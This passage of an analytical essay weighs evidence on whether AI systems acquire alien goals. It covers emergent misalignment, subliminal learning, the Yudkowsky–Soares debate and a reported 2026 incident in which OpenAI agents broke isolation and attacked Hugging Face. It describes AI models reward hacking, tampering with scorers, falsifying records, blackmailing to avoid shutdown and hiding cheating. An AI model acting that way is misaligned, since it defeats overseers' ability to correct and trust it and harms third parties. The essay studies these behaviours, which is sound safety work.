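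A strange long-term goal might still show through the instrumental goals that Bostrom expects very different agents to share. Mazeika and colleagues looked for a desire for power and for resistance to changes in a model's goals. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion, and this did not change with capability. With a few exceptions, more capable models were more opposed to gaining power by force. They were also less willing to accept a future in which their strongest preferences were reversed. Bostrom would predict this of a system with stable goals, but most people would also dislike having their deepest values reversed. The researchers say the result doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

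These indirect signs would be useful only if the model answered honestly. A scheming AI that recognized the test would report the preferences its developers hoped for, and greater capability would make its answers more coherent. Looking inside the network may not help much either, at least with the method in *Utility Engineering*. The researchers trained simple detectors to read an option's utility from a model's internal activity, using utilities fitted to the model's own answers as the training targets. The detectors worked better in larger models, but if the answers were false, the detectors would learn to read the false preferences.

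Attempts to correct values have the same problem. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another language model played a varied group of Americans. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The model clearly learned more than a list of answers, but a model trying to avoid further correction could have learned to give the same responses.

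Honest answers might also miss a goal that doesn't exist yet. An AI as unsure of its goals as Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would probably give inconsistent answers, like those Ajayi's team found in real models. Such inconsistency could mean that a model has no final goals, or that it has tendencies that could develop into several different goals and hasn't yet had to choose among them. Researchers could better tell these apart by repeating the questions after the model had spent a long time thinking about its earlier answers, and checking which preferences remained.

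## Unexpected traits traced back to training, 2023 to 2026

Language models have also shown odd traits that questionnaires had not covered, some in everyday use and some during experiments. How far such a trait supports the claim of alien values depends on whether anyone could have predicted it or explained it afterwards, and whether a human might have it too.

### Goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its answers asked colleagues to check those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and those of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. ChatGPT used the words in metaphors, and GPT-5.4 used them even more.

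ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was strongest with users who had picked the "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. This personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as any other response. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2 per cent of the data sets it checked, the reward for a nerdy style tended to be higher for answers that mentioned them.

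The developers gave this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins rose at nearly the same rate without them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a model's own answers mentioning goblins became training examples and strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool. The programmer Willison (2026) published the instruction, which forbids talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals" unless the user's question clearly calls for it.

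The goblins resemble the exclamation marks that the imaginary AI tutor came to want, because both began as just one of many patterns in the data. OpenAI's explanation is convincing, although the company doesn't report training a later model without the faulty reward and finding the habit gone. Many human writers also overuse a favourite image. The goblins were only a habit of speech, since nothing suggests that the models wanted more goblins to exist.

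### From insecure code to hostility

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a more worrying trait, known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Models with this trait may say that they want to harm people or take over the world.

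Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and also replaced the code with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models with 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Bad advice on any of the subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. When a user wanted money quickly, a version trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

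To look for the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separated the model's internal activity into 2.1 million patterns, called features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most during the bad training, then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether its answers turned malicious. The most influential feature responds strongly to pre-training documents that quote morally questionable characters. Strengthening it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models improves their behaviour. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm.

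Wang and colleagues think that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many characters during pre-training, including villains. A villain is more likely than an honest assistant to give dangerous advice, so training on dangerous advice strengthens the villain character along with its other traits. Two further results fit this explanation. The reasoning model o3-mini became misaligned even when it was trained only with a score that favoured wrong answers, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". A score contains much less information than a written example, so o3-mini probably already had a representation of such a character. The misalignment was also easy to remove, as GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1 per cent of the time after training on 120 examples of secure code.

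Later studies added evidence for the link with pre-training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers identified the relevant patterns before training any misaligned model, so the patterns can't simply be a result of that training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before the bad training to partly predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards.

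Villainous characters may not explain every case, though. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research that describes misalignment in human terms, reports on models that learned harmless aesthetic or scatological preferences. Between 4.5 and 5.9 per cent of their coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4 per cent in another team's experiment with deliberately bad code. Wang and colleagues also saw some misalignment in models that had become slightly incoherent after a few steps of training on ordinary human answers. Disturbing a model may therefore produce a few bad answers whatever the data contain. Training on bad advice seems to have a much larger effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 per cent of the time, though the tests differ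 too much for an exact comparison.

### When a model learns to cheat

Developers have no reason to train their products on bad advice, but they may accidentally reward cheating, as when a programming model passes its tests without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to reward hack on real programming problems. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it was more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight.

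In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Claude model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also expressed a desire for world domination, according to persona-garden-patch's *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, a set of notes on the company's later research. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other training runs, where misalignment rose clearly when a model began to cheat, with no such rise if the model never learned to. These cases are more relevant to future AI than the insecure code, because this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, can arise in ordinary training.

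The researchers could prevent most of the damage by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. They also trained the model on invented documents saying that cheating is compatible with good behaviour. The model came to agree, even in debates and when prompts pushed it to disagree, but cheating still made it misaligned. A model's stated opinion of cheating may therefore have little effect on what it learns from cheating.

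### The persona account

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, combine such results into a general account of AI assistants, based largely on their experience with Anthropic's Claude models. They think that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, much as a novelist does, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits explain most of the behaviour users see. This goes further than Wentworth's idea that training could turn a human concept into a motive, because a character has several motives that tend to occur together.

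Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond that way. Suppose a model starts with a 1 per cent chance that the Assistant is malicious, a 9 per cent chance that it is careless and a 90 per cent chance that it is careful. A malicious programmer leaves a security hole in 50 per cent of programs, a careless programmer in 10 per cent and a careful programmer in 0.1 per cent. After one flawed program, the chance that the Assistant is malicious rises to about 34 per cent, while the chance that it is careless is about 60 per cent and the chance that it is careful is about 6 per cent. After two, the chance that it is malicious is about 74 per cent. But if the user had asked for a flawed program, the probabilities would have stayed the same, because all three characters would have supplied one.

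This is how Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting, although they think it goes too far to treat all training as inference of this kind. The failed attempt with invented documents is harder for them to explain, because a model that really expected good assistants to cheat should have learned nothing bad about the Assistant from its own cheating.

Contrary to the claim of alien values, this account leads Marks and colleagues to expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, rather than from "unpredictable alien drives". When they gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding its secret goal, it continued that the goal was making paperclips. Its training is very unlikely to have rewarded this, so they conclude that the model took the goal from stories about AI. The prompt presupposed a secret goal, so the answer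 isn't evidence that Claude had one. But if an AI did come to want paperclips in this way, it would have the most famous example of an alien goal, and that goal could still be traced to its training.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, because something other than the Assistant might also have goals. At one extreme of the possibilities they describe, the network is itself an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and may one day stop. At the other, it is a neutral simulator, and only the characters have goals. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism for switching characters. For example, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged could learn to show each user whichever character held their attention, even if none of the characters cared about engagement. That goal would be easy to predict from the training.

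In one experiment by Marks and colleagues, a user describes a coin toss that will decide between a question about dice and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. Asked to continue the user's message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a result that led to the dice question 88 per cent of the time and to the poisoning request 1 per cent of the time. Across many versions of the test, the underlying pre-trained model usually favoured neither outcome. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected words that were supposed to be the user's. The researchers can explain this from either extreme, and say that such observations don't settle the question.

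Marks and colleagues also give reasons why the evidence so far may make their account look stronger than it is. Patterns that a network keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than patterns it develops later, so researchers would tend to find the earlier ones. Networks can also learn to pursue goals without any human examples, as programs did when they mastered chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone. Marks and colleagues expect much larger amounts of post-training to give networks more opportunity to learn such goals, although they didn't find that their account became less accurate during 2025.

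The account is also hard to refute. When a model answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute the error to the network's failure to portray a competent assistant. They are probably right in this case. But if a future AI did something no human character would do, someone could call that a failed portrayal too.

### Owls in the numbers

Unlike people, language models sometimes become fond of owls from reading lists of numbers. In experiments published in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and then had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. When they fine-tuned a "student" model on these sequences, it sometimes acquired the teacher's liking, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a typical design. The student starts as the same model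 as the teacher but without the instruction. It trains on 10,000 examples, filtered to remove any visible reference to the animal, and then answers 50 questions about its preferences. The effect can go beyond naming the animal, as in the answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" quoted in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

A network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this could happen. Suppose both weights start at zero, the numbers the network writes depend on *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls depends on *b* alone. The instruction to love owls has the same effect as raising *b* to 1, so the teacher writes the numbers for *a* + *b* = 1. A student that learns to copy them must also reach *a* + *b* = 1. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each, so the student ends up with half of the teacher's liking for owls. A student whose liking for owls depended on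 some third weight would learn to copy the numbers without coming to like owls.

Researchers still disagree about how subliminal learning works in real models. In the steering-vector explanation, the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, and the student learns the same shift. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The two explanations may be compatible, since a method that allows only simple changes could favour a single shift. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), which includes experiments with up to a million examples, links the strength of the effect to methods that restrain training. The effect is also unreliable. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard method produced a meaningful transfer in only one of four models.

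The persona account doesn't obviously predict any of this, because a list of random numbers doesn't indicate what sort of character wrote it. The liking for owls is human only because researchers chose it, and the two-weight example doesn't require a trait that people would recognize. Subliminal learning also makes traits harder to trace. The engineer in the tutor example could read every number here and still not trace the trait, unless she knew which model wrote them.

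### Words that models couldn't repeat

The least human behaviour came from older models. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behave strangely, including by insulting Watkins. In *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a discussion on social media, a user reported that when asked to repeat one of these tokens, "SolidGoldMagikarp", some models answered "distribute" and another answered "disperse".

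*SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traced the word "SolidGoldMagikarp" to a Reddit username, and other glitch tokens to the code of a shopping page, apparently for a dress. The usual explanation is that these strings were common in the text developers used to build the list of tokens but very rare in the text they used to train the models, so the models never learned what the tokens meant. ChatGPT appeared to handle them properly by mid-February 2023.

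Nobody would have predicted "distribute", and no person makes this kind of mistake. But it came from a gap in the models' learning rather than from a goal, so glitch tokens support only the weaker point that a network's behaviour can stop resembling a human's as soon as it encounters something its training hardly covered, which would happen often to a powerful AI.

### The best and worst things ever

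Reward models grade answers during post-training, so their mistakes can influence what a language model learns. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 answers, depending on the size of its vocabulary.

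One small model's best answers included love, wonder, hope and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. Its worst answers included slurs, murderers and Hitler. Another model from the same developer ranked freedom first and "homosexuals" almost last, and most of its worst answers were fragments of computer code. The researchers suspect that words for minorities appeared mostly in offensive examples that human raters had rejected, so the models learned to give the words themselves low scores.

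They then compared the models with a website where more than 12,000 people had ranked about 7,500 things by choosing between pairs. The average correlation implies that a model and the website agreed on which of two things was better roughly 65 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. Two models agreed about 78 per cent of the time.

| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among models |
|---|---|---|
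| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The people who used the website weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures of the items. Some of the differences also have likely explanations, such as training that penalizes sexual or offensive content. But while unconditional love ranked first for five models, "Sports bra" ranked first for one and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics, ranked first for another. Christian and colleagues mention these rankings without explaining them.

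They also searched for longer answers by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. One of the highest-scoring answers they found for the best thing ever includes the words "authentic Love" and ends with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" It scored 9.68, about twice the same model's score for "LOVE", its top single word for the greatest thing ever. Love, beauty and friendship are still recognizable in the answer, but no person would prefer it to a sensible sentence. This resembles the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

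*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced a difference in reward models' values to the pre-trained language models they were built from. Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, while those built on Meta's Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement. The pre-trained models already differed in the same way. When the researchers trained their own reward models, using identical data for both families, the difference appeared again and was surprisingly durable. A developer could have predicted it by comparing the pre-trained models, but had little reason to expect it without that comparison.

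### Why explained cases get published

Most of these traits were unexpected but could be explained afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this, because their own examples fit the same pattern. The traits are stronger evidence against premise 2, the claim that most goals consistent with the training are inhuman, because villains, cheats and a fondness for goblins are familiar from human life. The exceptions are the glitch tokens and the garbled praise of love, which come from inputs or searches far outside ordinary use.

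However, published cases are a biased sample, because researchers are more likely to publish a paper about an odd trait if they have found its cause. Suppose models have 100 odd traits and researchers can explain 40 of them. If they publish 30 of those 40 and only 3 of the other 60, 91 per cent of the published traits will have an explanation. An unexplained trait is more likely to appear as a detail in a study of something else, as the sports bra did.

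Betley and colleagues chose the insecure code and Cloud and colleagues chose the animals, so they knew from the start which training had produced the trait, even if they didn't know how. Only the goblins, the glitch tokens and the words that reward models scored highest were found in finished systems, when their causes were still unknown.

People also have to notice a trait before they can explain it. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins because goblins are funny. If the same faulty reward had favoured a certain rhythm of commas, the habit might have spread through several models without anyone complaining. Traits with no human meaning are therefore the least likely to be recorded, though they matter most for the claim of alien values.

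A company could reduce this bias by listing odd traits when employees first report them, then publishing how many it explained and how long that took. The delay matters because new models often learn from the output of older ones. GPT-5.5 had acquired its goblin habit before OpenAI knew the cause, and a dangerous trait could spread to a newer model in the same way.

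## The dispute over the evidence, September 2025 to December 2026

People would disagree about what an AI's odd traits show even if they had a complete record of them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the misbehaviour that companies and users have already reported supports their theory. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on their book's website, they accept that current AIs help most users most of the time. But an AI with strange drives could be just as helpful in ordinary conditions, so they look for evidence in unusual ones.

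### Six cases from 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases. In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a scenario Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models from several companies showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks, and one user reported that it apologized when he caught it, then cheated again where it was harder to spot. xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". After an update, ChatGPT became extremely flattering. Chatbots also encouraged some users' delusions, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite reports of psychosis and suicide.

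The evidence from Opus 4 and from the killing scenario is weaker than it sounds, because researchers set up situations that invited bad behaviour. Anthropic said that the released version of Opus 4 behaved roughly like other models, but that extreme actions such as blackmail, though rare, were more common than in earlier models. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Claude appears so often in such reports because Anthropic does most of the testing.

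Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the delusions at greatest length. Asked in the abstract, a chatbot will explain that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, but six hours into a conversation with one it may do exactly that. It may be unable to use its knowledge in that setting, or it may be pursuing a particular kind of user satisfaction, or even an upbeat rhythm in users' replies. They think the more likely cause is a mixture of factors too peculiar for anyone to guess. The case is good evidence that an AI can know what is kind without doing it, but weaker evidence of a peculiar goal, because a simple desire for approval would also explain the behavior.

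Yudkowsky and Soares also mention behaviour that seems less human. Long conversations between copies of Claude turned into gibberish, and GPT-5 wrote terrible prose that other models described as delightful. In Minecraft, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled other players into a small box to protect them from threats.

### Human failings or alien drives

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that all six cases are "distinctly human, not alien". They point out that Hitler was a real person and wildly antisemitic, and that such behaviour is rare among chatbots, most of which are no more antisemitic than most people. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested making humans more intelligent, and Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that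 are morally similar to humans.

They are right that people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. But blackmail to avoid shutdown would serve almost any final goal, so it can't show whether the AI's goal is human or alien, and Yudkowsky and Soares need it to show that the goal is alien.

The two sides also use the word "alien" differently. Yudkowsky and Soares call a drive alien if it aims at something nobody intended, which would include a drive to flatter users. Barnett and colleagues ask whether humans behave the same way. Carlsmith uses a third standard, calling a motive human-like if human concepts structure it. By that standard, an AI that wanted paperclips, as people understand the word, would have a human-like motive, even though no person wants to fill the universe with them. The six cases show that developers get drives they didn't intend, but give little reason to think those drives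 would seem bizarre to people.

Barnett and colleagues also dismiss the strange behaviour that people produce with jailbreaks, texts written to make a model ignore its rules. They see no reason to expect that a superintelligence would operate in an environment where inputs are chosen to make it fail. That argument doesn't explain the Minecraft case, which their essay doesn't discuss. Few people would protect a friend by bricking him in, but Claude's behaviour looks more like a poor understanding of protection than a desire to build boxes.

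One commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues called the argument about alien preferences a red herring, because a single superintelligent human would also carry a high risk of disaster. If the commenter is right, Barnett and colleagues could be right about alien drives without having shown that AI is safe.

### Whether anything could refute the theory

Barnett and colleagues' larger complaint is that the theory makes no testable predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence. Every day millions of people use AIs in situations that never appeared in training, often with new tools. They think the theory would most naturally predict that AIs in these situations would plot to kill everyone, yet people rarely, if ever, catch one doing so.

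Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Developers train a model until it describes itself as friendly, so the description reveals little about its actual goals. A model can play a grizzled sea captain without becoming one, and they think the same is true of a kind assistant. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this of anybody. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

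The comparison with the colleague relies on people already knowing that hardly any office workers are poisoners. Nobody has similar knowledge of AIs that could overpower humanity. But Barnett and colleagues are right that the possibility of a hidden motive is no reason to think it likely.

Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares replied that a logical argument about future systems doesn't need examples from present ones. One commenter said that he could devise a strategy of deceiving developers during training, even if current models couldn't, and thought this was reason enough to worry about models smarter than people. He also complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, added that an AI that didn't believe it could escape or take over might not try. *Thoughts on likelihood of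 existential risks*, a fairly optimistic response to the Mechanize essay, still accepts that an unfalsifiable argument can be right.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands to see a catastrophe before believing in one. A chemist can predict that a tank will burst at 20 atmospheres, though it has always held at 5, but only because she has measured the strength of steel. The argument for alien values starts from premises about what training does, which researchers can examine in existing systems. If its defenders say that current models are too weak or too well disguised to provide evidence, they can't also use the six cases as evidence.

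### Counting good behaviour as well as bad

Carlsmith makes a similar complaint about bias in an essay he wrote shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, in which he speaks only for himself. He says people who worry about alignment count it as evidence when a chatbot threatens someone, as Microsoft's Bing did in 2023, but don't count the absence of more such incidents as evidence in the other direction. He argues that they should learn from the good cases as well as the bad ones.

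Suppose a model with alien drives would misbehave in 3 per cent of unusual situations, and a model with human-like drives in 1 per cent. One case of misbehaviour would favour alien drives by 3 to 1, while one case of good behaviour would favour human-like drives by only 99 to 97. But cases of good behaviour add up, so although three cases of misbehaviour in 100 situations would favour alien drives by nearly 4 to 1, one case in 100 would favour human-like drives by about 2.5 to 1. A list of six incidents is therefore not enough to tell which kind of drives a model has, because it omits all the unusual situations in which nothing went wrong.

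A commenter answered that the incidents barely changed Yudkowsky and Soares's minds because they were already pessimistic and hadn't expected bad cases so early. They don't consider good behaviour in new circumstances much evidence either. This is consistent if they expect weak systems to behave well whatever their drives are, but it means their confidence has to come almost entirely from theory.

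Carlsmith gives other reasons to doubt that training produces a tangle of alien drives. Researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can recognize, although he warns that these are also the easiest to find. Fairly basic post-training has also produced good behaviour that carries over, imperfectly, to many situations unlike those in training.

He still finds it quite plausible that current models would turn out to have strange motives if we understood them properly. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AIs for deception, published models' private reasoning in a study of scheming, and parts of it gave him a creepy impression of an alien mind. So he asks what would follow if the premise were true.

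### Strange motives and safe refusals

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one of an AI's many drives will probably be open-ended, so the AI could always get a little more of what it wants by taking more resources. Carlsmith replies that having a reason to seize power doesn't mean an AI will try. It may also be averse to the means or deterred by the risk of failing, and developers can limit its opportunities. An open-ended drive would be enough to make it try only if taking over had almost no downside for the AI.

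He puts most of his hope in motives that concern actions rather than results. A person who refuses to lie doesn't try to minimize the number of lies in the world, or even the number she tells in her lifetime. She may refuse to lie today even if refusing leads her to tell five lies next year. Similarly, an AI could refuse to resist shutdown, even if the shutdown prevented it from following instructions later.

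Such an AI might not need the exact human concept of honesty. Carlsmith imagines one that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. He compares this AI to an image classifier that recognizes cats in new photographs, even though it relies on features people don't use and is fooled by some pictures that wouldn't fool a person. Deciding whether a plan is dishonest is like recognizing a cat, while designing the best possible future is more like producing the most cat-like image imaginable, where a small error in the concept can matter enormously. The argument about slightly wrong values concerns extreme optimization, and Carlsmith knows of no comparable argument that slightly wrong standards for refusing harmful actions would usually lead to a catastrophe.

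The analogy works best if an AI judges the plans it happens to come across. Suppose its standard, schmonesty, wrongly permits one dishonest plan in 10,000. An AI that considers one dishonest plan a day would permit one about every 27 years. But an AI that wants power and searches through 100,000 dishonest plans for one that its standard permits would find about ten.

If an AI badly wants a result and developers block one route to it, the AI may find a similar route that they didn't think to block. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. Carlsmith concedes the problem and notes that it would arise even for an AI with perfectly human moral rules. He also concedes that the AI must give its rules the right weight. An AI that cares too little about honesty will lie when enough is at stake, and one that cares too much may be useless because almost any statement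 carries some risk of being false.

Developers cannot avoid the difficulty by building only AIs without ambitions, because customers will want some that pursue results over years. Strange motives add to the difficulty because they make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict and could lead it to scheme. A commenter on the essay doubted that rules against harmful actions would ever become more than an outer layer in an AI trained to get results. He thought the AI might come to see an operator's order to stop as another obstacle to its task.

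Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to be constantly in situations radically unlike its training, simply because it has more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid much of this difference. They could make an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then test and train it at its new level before using it. They could also keep checking a random sample of its work, so that it couldn't tell which tasks counted as training.

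### Motives in the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 a break-in by OpenAI's agents tested both Carlsmith's hopes and his reading of earlier incidents. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the report of an inquiry by the AI evaluation organization METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

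The agents' written reasoning shows fairly clearly what they wanted. They had quickly found a way to work out the answers without solving the tasks, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would disqualify them for it. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and computing resources that the agents could share. They also tried to falsify records of their own actions, but their target was nearly always the scorer, and they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

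OpenAI's technical report, quoted by Reece (2026), names persistence as a key cause. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer. The journalist Fareed Zakaria, quoted in a Common Dreams opinion piece, attributes the break-in to qualities that people would normally want and that OpenAI had trained into the models, namely persistence, collaboration and resourcefulness.

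Commentators disagreed about whether to call this going rogue. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace*, one expert compares the agents to a dog that is told to fetch a ball and runs through an open gate to find one in the park. Scott Alexander objects in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that the agents were misaligned and did go rogue, even if in some sense they were only doing what OpenAI had told them. Alexander's argument is more convincing, because the agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. But an AI can go rogue in pursuit of an ordinary goal, and these agents were pursuing a passing score, a goal that is very easy to trace. Carlsmith's observation that no AI had yet gone rogue for a markedly alien goal therefore still holds.

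The incident gives less support to Carlsmith's hope that AIs will refuse harmful actions. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the agents kept to one boundary by not trying to manipulate people into helping them. They crossed others, against the spirit of values that OpenAI had taught them in other settings. One agent that had obtained access credentials noted that the other agents hadn't prohibited using them elsewhere, and concluded that it could try them to see what they gave access to. It gave the agents' own rules more weight than OpenAI's. The incident is a fairly clear example of both problems that Carlsmith concedes: an AI may give a prohibition too little weight, and it may search for whatever the remaining rules allow.

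Carlsmith also hoped that if a few copies of an AI went rogue, people could rely on the rest to help stop them. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part, though many may never have found the messages. But *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a forum post about the incident, points out that none of the agents involved told a human. If 1,200 people discovered a cheating ring and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it is about one in 170,000. The agents weren't independent, because most of the activity came from copies of one model, and a motive that is familiar in one person can have very unfamiliar results when it is repeated a thousand times.

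### Sacrifices for the collective

Some agents put their own tasks at risk to help others, which is the hardest behaviour to explain. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents didn't free-ride on each other's work, and that they pressured one another into sacrifices "in a very human way". Several agents ended their runs early to get information about the scorer that only the remaining agents could use.

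One agent promised to make such a sacrifice, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its word because the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent noted that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining budget, but that going ahead was fair, and it apparently did. But the agent that first proposed experiments of this kind cancelled its own experiment minutes before the end because it decided the risk to its task was too great.

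Some of the agents sacrificed less than it appears, because they thought they had already ruined their chances of a passing score. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help.

*Liquid Intelligence*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes that "we are obviously dealing with very alien minds". It rejects general altruism as an explanation for the agents' behavior, because their concern didn't extend to the humans running the company. It also disputes the explanation that copies of a model cooperate because each expects the others to decide as it does, citing experiments with cooperation games. But its description of the results contradicts its conclusion, so the experiments can't settle the question. The essay instead suggests that these agents have no firm boundary between themselves and others, though it calls this idea unproven. Training rewards a model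 for producing text that leads to success, and a message from another agent may become part of that text.

A less exotic explanation is that agents that shared information earned higher scores in training, which would have strengthened the habit whether or not OpenAI wanted it. OpenAI says it deliberately lets agents delegate work and communicate in a fraction of its training and test runs. It also reports that unsanctioned message boards appeared in May and June during reinforcement learning of several research models, one of which later drove the attack. Nobody outside the company has established that training had this effect. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to specific training runs or emerged unexpectedly.

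Wijk and colleagues couldn't answer that question in their six days at OpenAI. Their inquiry mostly covered a single week of July, and they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say the text discloses every removal that was important to their conclusions. Their account of why the agents they investigated acted as they did is the best available, but it can't rule out a motive that those agents never wrote down.

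Less is publicly known about motives in other incidents. Common Dreams mentions hacking incidents reported by Anthropic and Google. Pachocki thinks a model from another company probably used motivated reasoning in some recent incidents. In his view, a model may begin with well-meaning thoughts, but enough training on very hard objectives teaches it to bend those thoughts until they permit whatever achieves the objective. People also reason this way. If he is right, the failing is a familiar one, but values learned from human text would be a poor safeguard against it.

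### What would distinguish the theories

Barnett and colleagues expect the most plausible future risks to have direct precedents, such as flattery and reward hacking, in existing systems. The break-in fits this prediction well, since it was reward hacking on a huge scale. They also expect developers to find and fix problems as AIs gradually become more powerful. They argue that an AI will pass through a stage at which it resembles Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world.

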